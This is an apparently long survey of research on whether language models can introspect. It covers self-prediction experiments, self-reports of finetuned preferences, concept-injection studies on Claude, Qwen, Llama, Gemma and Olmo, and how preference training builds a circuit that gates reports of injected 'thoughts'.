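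Naphade and colleagues also found a result that simulation doesn't easily explain. They asked GPT-5.2 to decide ethical dilemmas after reasoning, to decide them at once, and to predict at once what it would decide after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned decisions than the immediate decisions were. The model may have used knowledge of its own habits, or the request to predict may have made it consider the dilemma more broadly, without any self-knowledge. In a similar comparison with Qwen3-32B, the request to predict spread the model's attention over more of the text at a layer near the end of the network, which fits the second explanation.

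### Labels made from a model's own activations

All these tests concern behaviour, which outsiders can observe. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied activations instead in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations and split sentences into two groups by how far along it their activations fell. They then showed the model labelled examples, without explaining the labels, and had it label new sentences.

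Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. The sentences described moral or immoral acts, and the model did best on the direction that separated the two. It did less well on directions with no clear meaning, particularly those along which the activations varied little. Its accuracy also stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor a small part of its activations.

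But Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these matched or beat the model however many examples both had seen. A model could therefore succeed by learning which kinds of sentence get each label, without monitoring itself.

In another control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels before using them to find a direction. The result was still a real direction in the activations, but it no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. This control is less conclusive than the success of the input-only classifiers, because the new direction may have been harder to learn from examples.

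Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false evidence about familiar facts, for example that the capital of France is Rome. From labelled examples, the models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured the true answer. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

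A network computes its activations from its input, so anyone with a copy of the network could reproduce them exactly. Privileged access therefore can't mean access to information that no outsider could get. The paper on temperature by Song, Lederman and colleagues proposes a practical standard, under which a system introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A classifier that reads only the input words needs far less computation than an 8-billion-parameter model, so the success on activation labels doesn't meet this standard.

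Li and colleagues also found that models could shift their activations towards a given label by writing suitable sentences. But a model that has worked out that one label means "immoral" can do this simply by writing about something immoral.

### Reporting habits learned in finetuning

Researchers can give a model a new habit and then ask about it, so that the model can't rely on general knowledge to answer. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to make risky choices or to write insecure computer code, without describing these habits to them. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or their code as insecure.

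Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did the same with precise numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features. A decision-maker always preferred the option with the higher value of

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the option's score on a feature and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other three features don't matter. A flat scoring 0.9 on height and 0.5 on area is worth 52 to him, and one scoring 0.4 and 0.1 is worth 28, so he takes the flat with the high ceilings.

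GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker, without being given the weights that the decision-maker placed on each feature. Their new choices closely followed those intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they had weighted each feature. The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. The original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, gave reports that were nearly unrelated to those implied weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result.

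When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Correlations also rose for new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The highest correlation found in people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

Stored facts could explain these reports even if the model doesn't inspect its decision process. Training a model to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also teach it that Macbeth likes high ceilings, as reading about his choices would. When asked, the model could recall this as it would a fact about anyone else. Likewise, human writing links risky choices with people who call themselves risk-takers, so training on the choices could make that self-description more likely. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a similar explanation for the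 insecure code. In each case, training would separately affect what the model does and what it reports, and the report would be true even if it didn't depend on the decision process.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect. The experiment also doesn't establish privileged access, because an outsider who saw Macbeth's choices could estimate his weights. The researchers used the models' choices in the same way to estimate the weights the models were using.

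In a simpler case, Naphade and colleagues finetuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its responses to 500 questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. They never trained it to predict anything about itself, but it became much better at naming the words it had learned to write when asked what its first or second word would be. Self-prediction can thus arise as a by-product of ordinary finetuning. It may require very little, however, because the training linked each question to a word, and the same link could produce that word when the model is asked about its response. The researchers also made the task easier by restricting its predictions to the 50 words.

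### Do deciding and reporting share a computation?

To tell a stored description from a report that depends on the decision process, researchers have to look inside the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the random-weights experiment on open models. The Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately, and it did so late. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

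A model's ability to report its preferences seems to depend on where in the network they are located. By removing the newly trained weights layer by layer, the team found that the later version of the model relied on layers five or six places earlier. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A further experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in all 40 layers couldn't report its preferences accurately, but it did much better when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

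Atkinson and colleagues then proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to check whether a report is true. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to a model's decisions, and separately how much it contributed to its reports. With these scores written as two lists, *a* and *b*, the similarity is

(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and around 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. In 32 models that reported accurately, the average was 0.34. In 32 matched models that made equally good decisions but reported badly, it was 0.08. The accurate models relied most on layer 38 for both tasks. The others relied on layer 38 for reports but on layer 49 for decisions.

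The test needs a wider trial because the team built all the accurate models on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The scores might partly reflect some other difference between the two versions.

If the result holds, it counts against the idea that models that report their preferences accurately rely on a separate description of themselves. Such a model would instead store each preference once and use it both to decide and to report. Its reports would then depend on the state that drives its decisions, as introspection requires, but the test doesn't show that the model represents the preference as its own. It might be using a stored fact about Macbeth, that he likes high ceilings, both to choose his flat and to report the preference.

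### What appears without training, and what training can install

Whether these abilities are convergent depends partly on how much extra training the researchers had to give the models before the test. The table sorts the main results by that training.

| Ability | Extra training | Better than an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting one's own word probabilities or temperature | None | No |
| Explaining answers and predicting short responses | None | Yes, but resemblance could explain it |
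| Reporting new preferences or learned words | On the behaviour only | Not tested |
| Predicting properties of short answers | On self-predictions | Yes, but resemblance could explain it |
| Predicting reactions to follow-up questions or changed prompts | On self-predictions | No |

Only the two 2026 studies in the second row provide evidence that self-prediction appears on its own. Both tested finished models, so their results could depend on something in the developers' post-training. The evidence that models can be trained to predict their own behaviour is much stronger, and covers models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba (Qwen).

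The reports of new preferences fall in between, because nobody rewarded the models for reporting them. Most of the Qwen models that learned to choose well could not describe their choices, so such reports are not a reliable by-product of learning a preference. Even among models that made equally good decisions, the ability to describe them depended on the model's size, how long it trained and which layers the training changed. Atkinson and colleagues also tested two Gemma 4 models, and again only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, reported its preferences accurately. Accurate self-report may become more common as models grow, but so far it is contingent on details of training that hardly affect the behaviour being reported.

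## Can models detect changes made to their internal activity?

An outsider who knows enough about a model's past behaviour can often describe the model as well as it can describe itself. Concept injection rules this out because an experimenter changes the model's activations without changing the text. The experimenter then asks the model whether anything has happened, and anyone who had only the text would have to guess the answer.

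### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. The first step is to find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it began to answer. Lindsey then subtracted the model's average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that mostly represents bread.

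The experimenter then gives the model a different text and changes its activations *h* at that layer to

*h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the bread prompt produces (3, 1) and the other prompts average (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0). An injection of strength 2 turns activations of (0, 5) into (4, 5).

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

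The injection continues while the model writes, so it also pushes the model towards writing about bread, and the model could notice this by reading its own words. In one trial with the concept "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought. Any reader of the answer could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming it, named it correctly and wrote coherently. When the "yes" comes first, the model has not yet written anything that reveals the injection, so the information must have come from the activations.

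Injections could also produce an early "yes" by making a model more likely to agree with anything. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The injections did not make the model say yes more often.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true.
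2. *Grounding.* The description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to is accurate but not grounded.
3. *Internality.* The state affects the description from inside the network, and not through words the model has already written. The "amphitheaters" answer fails here.
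4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while it describes it.

The last criterion excludes some reports that are true and depend on the model's internal state. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love", it might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. The report would be true, but the model wouldn't have recognised its internal state before finishing the sentence.

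Lindsey acknowledges that the study does not test metacognitive representation directly, so the evidence for it is indirect. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so something in the network has to turn the injection into a "yes". This mechanism might be a representation of the model's own state, or it might be as crude as the tripwire that Singh and colleagues describe, which prints a sentence whenever activations grow too large.

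### Four experiments on Claude

The first experiment, described above, used 50 concepts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so chance can't explain the difference.

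Failures were more common than successes. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones produced garbled text. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. When the prompt omitted the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

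In the second experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while each model read a sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so the injection didn't simply overwrite what they had read. But this is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than the first experiment, because the injection itself makes a model more likely to say the injected word when asked for one.

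The third experiment tested whether models use such information when nobody asks them to introspect. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer to a question, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the inserted answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with what it had earlier been preparing to say.

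Training would tend to favour checking whether a word was expected, because this helps a model predict the text that follows and helps an assistant resist users who write part of its answer for it. But nobody injects concepts during ordinary training, so training can't have directly rewarded a model for detecting them.

The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal activity. Lindsey asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that topic. The match was closer than when they were told not to think about it. Every model showed this difference, and it was often larger in older models. Offering models a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as instructing them to. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection, since a network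 could attend more to a word that the prompt marks as important.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the study, generally did best across the experiments. Among the other seven, success at detecting injections did not follow capability closely. Some older models were reluctant to take part. Some variants trained to refuse less did better, but others often reported injections that had not happened. Each variant shared a base model with the released version, so the differences between them must come from post-training.

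The experiments don't seem to measure a single ability either. In Opus 4.1, the first two experiments shared the same best layer for injections, but the experiment with forced answers worked best at an earlier layer, just past the middle of the network. Since all the models came from one company, they count as little more than one independent case.

### Noticing that something is odd without knowing what

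Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, excluding incoherent answers. Even at the best layer for naming, Qwen named the right concept only 14% of the time and Llama 13%.

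When the models guessed wrong, they mostly guessed common, concrete words, whatever the injected concept was. Three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. A model that had partly identified the concept might have guessed something related, such as "ship" or "water" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect an anomaly but not what it is about.

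They also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were at later layers. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results suggest that Qwen first reports an anomaly, and the continuing injection then sometimes pushes it towards the right word. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also describes detection as far more reliable than identification.

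Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received one as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen with an injection answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often, 54% of the time, when asked about an injection into itself, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. But the 54% should be compared with these other rates rather than with the 0% in trials without an injection.

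In small models, this bias towards "yes" can fully explain the apparent detection of injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount whatever the question. The experimenters therefore asked models which of several sentences had been altered, since a bias towards "yes" can't help with that question. Models with at least 2 to 3 billion parameters could do this, while those with 1 billion did no better than chance.

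*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides evidence from a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, against the simplest version of the bias, in which injections work only by pushing activations in a single "yes" direction. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the experimenters pushed its activations from the first concept towards the second and when they pushed them the opposite way. If that were the only mechanism, at most one of the two pushes should have produced a "yes".

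### Signals that fade before the output

A model may carry information about an injection and still deny that it happened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter method. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed, and stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could use only what remained in its stored activations, because the injection was no longer active and its own words gave it nothing to infer from.

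With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the team added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's findings, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations of a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64. Around layer 60, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two models on trials where the final answer was "no". A model's answer can therefore understate what the network has detected, so a "no" is weak evidence that the model can't detect injections.

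The middle layers also held information about *which* concept Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the best prompt, this choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the right answer, roughly the same as narrowing nine options to three. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

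This seems to conflict with content-agnostic detection. But traces of an injected concept can persist in the activations and affect a later choice without the model recognising them as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. So the network retains some of the content, but hasn't been shown to use it when reporting an injection.

The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model was right 68% to 84% of the time when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient (chance is 50%). It did about as well when the prompt incorrectly described finetuning of its weights as when the prompt correctly described an injection, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the two. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75% to 38% with the document that had helped Qwen. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual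 questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

### Would a strange prompt do the same?

Singh and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. In Lindsey's first experiment, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only unusual states would pass.

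To separate the two, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with apples and had to mention them in every response. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should report no injection on these trials. The table shows how often two of the models answered "injection" when they had to choose between "injection" and "no injection".

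| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Injected a concept | 11% | 36% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt only | 49% | 33% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but they also often reported the prompts as injections. A fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported anything.

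With only two options, "injection" was not clearly the wrong answer when a prompt had tried to make the model think of something, because the model had no option for attributing this to the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option, and none of the models reliably told the two kinds of interference apart. The 70-billion-parameter Llama came closest, with one wording of the question. It answered "injection" on 40% of injection trials, 17% of prompt trials and 12% of trials with no interference. So it had some sensitivity to the difference, but on injection trials it answered "prompt manipulation" almost as often (38%).

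For these open models, then, a "yes" is not specific evidence that someone has changed their activations. It is unknown whether the same is true of Claude, because outside researchers can't inject concepts into it. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the manipulation was written in the prompt and a model could have identified it just by reading. Missing it suggests that the models struggled with the task itself, and a stronger model could pass this part of the test without monitoring its activations.

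Knowing that one has a thought is also different from knowing where it came from. A person can notice a tune in their head without remembering whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that a real self-monitor might not know the source of its states. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests knowledge of source in models that process images, by checking whether they report an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

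### What would anomaly detection amount to?

Even if the objection is right and these models only detect anomalies in general, they would still have a form of access to their internal states. The text on an injection trial is ordinary, so the detector must be responding to activations that don't fit the text. Lindsey points out that it can't just compare them with one fixed standard, because what counts as normal depends on the prompt. Like the tripwire, such a detector would count as self-monitoring in the functional sense if the model acted on its signal.

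Detecting such changes might still fall short of introspection in the strong sense. A detector that responds the same way to a strange prompt and to strange activations may represent only that something is unusual, not that the unusual thing is in the model itself. The dolphin Natua's hesitation raised a similar problem.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the choice between the two explanations. It counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria. In the experiment, models read ten words, with a concept injected either at one of them or not at all, and had to give the position of the injection or answer "none". Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B found the position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

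Random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just reacting to large activations the way the tripwire does. The models also could not reliably identify the position when the researchers replaced the word there with the concept's name. Changing the text therefore had a different effect from changing the activations, which partly answers Singh and colleagues. But a single unexpected word is a much milder manipulation than a page about being obsessed with apples. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

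In all three models, one small group of network components mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and another mainly affected where it said the change was. The researchers set the first group's activity to what it had been during an injection at one position, and the second group's to what it had been during an injection at another. When the models named a position, it was usually the second one. The report therefore depends on at least two separable steps, which makes it less likely that the model simply translates the change into words. This doesn't establish that either step represents the change as a change in the model itself.

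Finding the altered position may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences while Olmo 3 32B read them. They trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11%). In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99% of the time and the model 90%.

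Even before training, when the weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time. A strong injection apparently leaves a trace that the transformer design carries forward without training, so the model only has to learn to detect it. How well it does so depends partly on the injection layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected the patterns at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the base model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%.

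### How specific is the trait that recurs?

Detecting internal changes can mean several things, listed here from least to most specific because vague traits recur more easily than specific ones.

| Ability | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|
| Carrying a readable trace of the change | Even in untrained Olmo networks |
| Reporting that something is odd, or where | Claude, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Olmo models, under suitable conditions |
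| Naming the injected concept | Claude, Qwen and Llama models, but in a minority of trials |
| Telling an injection from a manipulative prompt | Not reliably in any of the open models tested |
| Representing the change as a change in oneself | Not directly tested |

The trace in untrained networks comes from their architecture, so its recurrence is not evidence of what training favours. Reporting an anomaly is the best candidate for convergence, since models from several developers have done it. But these models are all transformers trained on similar text, and "notices an anomaly" is so broad a description that very different mechanisms could fit it. Models that represent their own states would be much stronger evidence that self-monitoring is inevitable, but no instance has been confirmed yet.

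Direct training can make detection much more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models much smaller than Claude to detect these changes, and Singh and colleagues cite a detection rate of 95.5% with no false alarms for one of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. So an ordinary language model can easily learn this ability, even though ordinary training develops it only weakly.

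Ordinary training never includes injections, so any ability it produces to detect them must be a by-product. One possible source is a general check on whether activity fits its context. Such a check would help any network predict text, so it should appear in base models too. The evidence is mixed. The Olmo base model could point to the altered sentence, but the base models Lindsey tested could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

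## At which stage of training does detection of internal changes appear?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by a team based partly at Anthropic, tested saved checkpoints for the ability to report injections, then repeated one stage of training, changing one ingredient at a time. Among studies of self-monitoring, it comes closest to Lenski's replays of evolution from frozen bacteria.

### Why a detection rate means little by itself

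The team used Lindsey's question about injected thoughts and had another language model classify the answers. The *detection rate* is the share of trials with an injection on which the model coherently says yes. The *false-positive rate* is the same share for trials without an injection. A model that says yes at random has the same rate on both, so the useful measure is

detection rate − false-positive rate.

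The base version of Gemma 3 27B output "yes" on about 40% of the trials with an injection and 42.3% of the trials without one. If half of all trials have an injection, only about 49% of the "yes" answers come from trials with one, so the answer is useless for detecting injections.

The finished Gemma assistant said yes on about 38% of injected trials and on none of the trials without an injection. Post-training therefore removed the false alarms and left the rate of correct reports about the same. If it had only made the model more reluctant to say yes, the model would have lost correct reports too.

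Each prompt includes a trial number, and the team found no false alarms with the numbers 1 to 10, but some other numbers caused false reports. "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect a thought about apples. Apples were also the most common wrong guess by Qwen and Llama in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments.

### From pretraining to preference optimisation

The team then tested Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base model and the next checkpoint, taken after supervised finetuning, both gave many false alarms. The finetuned checkpoint's difference was −11.5 percentage points, meaning that yes answers were less common with an injection than without one. After preference optimisation with DPO, false alarms fell almost to zero and the difference rose to +9.8 points.

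Incoherent answers could produce a negative difference even if the model isn't noticing injections and denying them. Strong injections can garble a model's writing, and the classifier counted incoherent answers as "no". A model that often says yes without an injection may therefore seem to say yes less often with one.

Even after DPO, the model both reported a thought and named the right concept on only 3.5% of injected trials. The comparison leaves out Olmo's RL-Zero variant, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect without preference optimisation.

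These results seem to contradict those of Rubin and colleagues, whose Olmo base model could usually find the altered sentence, but the tasks differ. A model choosing one of nine sentences can pick whichever stands out most, while a model answering yes or no must also judge whether the disturbance is larger than usual. Their best results also came from injections at the start of the network. Pretraining may produce a signal of the disturbance, and post-training may add a threshold for reporting it.

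### Changing one ingredient at a time

Each stage of Olmo's training used different data as well as a different method, so comparing the checkpoints alone can't show whether the data or the method mattered. The team therefore retrained the supervised checkpoint several times on 5,000 preference pairs from Olmo's own data, varying the method.

DPO depends on a contrast. For each pair, let *a* be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, and *b* the amount by which it has raised that of the rejected one. The loss is

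−ln σ(β(*a* − *b*)),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. With β at 0.1, raising both answers by 5 leaves the loss at its starting value of 0.69. Raising the preferred answer by 2 and lowering the rejected one by 3 reduces the loss to 0.47. The model therefore has to learn what separates the two answers. Supervised finetuning rewards it for making the preferred answer more likely, whatever happens to the rejected one.

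| Training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without reference to the starting model | +12.8 |
| DPO applied straight to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Supervised finetuning on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised finetuning on rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

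The shuffled run used the same texts and the same loss as standard DPO, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in about half of the pairs. The ability vanished, so neither the texts nor the form of the loss was enough. Supervised finetuning on the preferred answers also failed to produce it, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model (−15.6). The successful runs all used a consistent contrast between better and worse answers. The supervised stage wasn't necessary, since DPO also worked on the base model.

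The subject of the pairs mattered much less. The team sorted the pairs into eight domains, such as code, safety and multilingual text. Leaving out any one domain still gave a difference of +8.3 to +14.2. Training on a single domain gave a difference of +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual text), though the safety result is not clearly above zero. The difference was positive in all 16 runs, so the original result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

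The settings mattered more. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 eliminated the difference in Olmo (−0.3). When the team applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the best setting produced only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished assistant. The setting that worked best for Olmo produced −4.9. Preference training on these pairs can explain only a small part of Gemma's ability. Google's post-training probably included data or stages that the team couldn't reproduce.

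### Why would learning to prefer some answers help?

Olmo's developers didn't collect their preference pairs to teach a model about injections, and the researchers did not identify how training on them produces the ability. The false alarms suggest one explanation. A base model continues a text as some writer might, and a writer telling a story about a scientist who plants thoughts in a machine may well have the machine notice something. Supervised finetuning shows the model only good answers, while preference pairs also mark tempting answers as worse, so the model may learn from them to withhold plausible but unsupported claims. It would then say "no" by default when asked about an injected thought.

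Such a default would by itself bring both rates to zero, so the injection must also be able to override it. Rubin and colleagues' classifiers could already detect a trace of the injection in a base model. Preference training might therefore only have to build the default and connect it to that trace.

Other research suggests that post-training changes how models use information they already have. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with what simple classifiers could read from their activations. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether statements containing a negation were true. Several base models' answers made little use of this information, and post-training corrected those answers.

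However, post-training made the models' answers worse on average when they had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the decline happened during supervised finetuning. Supervised finetuning, like preference optimisation, can therefore change the link between a signal and an answer, sometimes for the worse.

### A circuit that lifts a default "no"

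The team found evidence of a default "no" inside the finished Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks down a layer's activity into *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern in text. From injection to report, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. The injection disturbs the activations at layer 37 of 62.
2. In the layers just after it, a huge number of features respond, and they respond more strongly to larger disturbances. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others normally respond to interjections or abrupt transitions.
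3. Together, these early features suppress a much smaller group from layer 45 onwards, which the team calls gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model to answer "no".
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

To test this, the team reset up to 200 gates to their undisturbed values during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their disturbed values on trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" made no real difference. The injection seems to work mainly by weakening what blocks a "yes", and much less by directly promoting one.

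The team had to reset about 441,000 early features to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, so no small set of them was essential.

The most influential gate also activates in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". It responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, so post-training apparently developed this part of the circuit rather than just uncovering it. The features come from a separately trained approximation of the network, so they may not match the network's own computation exactly, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* notes.

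Even the finished model detected far fewer injected concepts than it could. Researchers trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to the activations at one layer on every trial. When they tested the model on 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Because the vector was the same with or without an injection, the information needed to tell the two apart must already have been in the network. Training models to decline requests can also hide the ability.

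### Does detection improve with size?

Larger models often do better, but the trend depends on how researchers measure it. In the sentence-finding test from *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model failed, while the 3-billion and 8-billion models scored about 65% and 88% at their best layer and strength, where guessing gives 20%. In another test, with ten sentences and scores averaged over many layers and strengths, the three models scored 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%, where guessing gives 10%. The larger models could locate injections at favourable layers and strengths, but not reliably across the full range tested.

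The researchers then trained these models on examples of their own altered activations. The smallest model improved the most, from 9.6% to 60.6%, well above the 3-billion-parameter model (34.7%) and the 8-billion-parameter model (28.3%). Its small size therefore did not prevent it from learning the ability. But its score depended on the details of training, reaching only 28.2% when the injections always came at the same layer and 14.9% when the researchers injected random patterns instead of concepts.

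They also report that the skill carried over to a second task, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The model reached 100% at its best layer and strengths, so the skill transferred in some settings, but far from all of them.

*Steering Awareness* trained seven finished assistants to report injections, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

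| Model | Parameters | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 5.8% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.7% | 86.9% |

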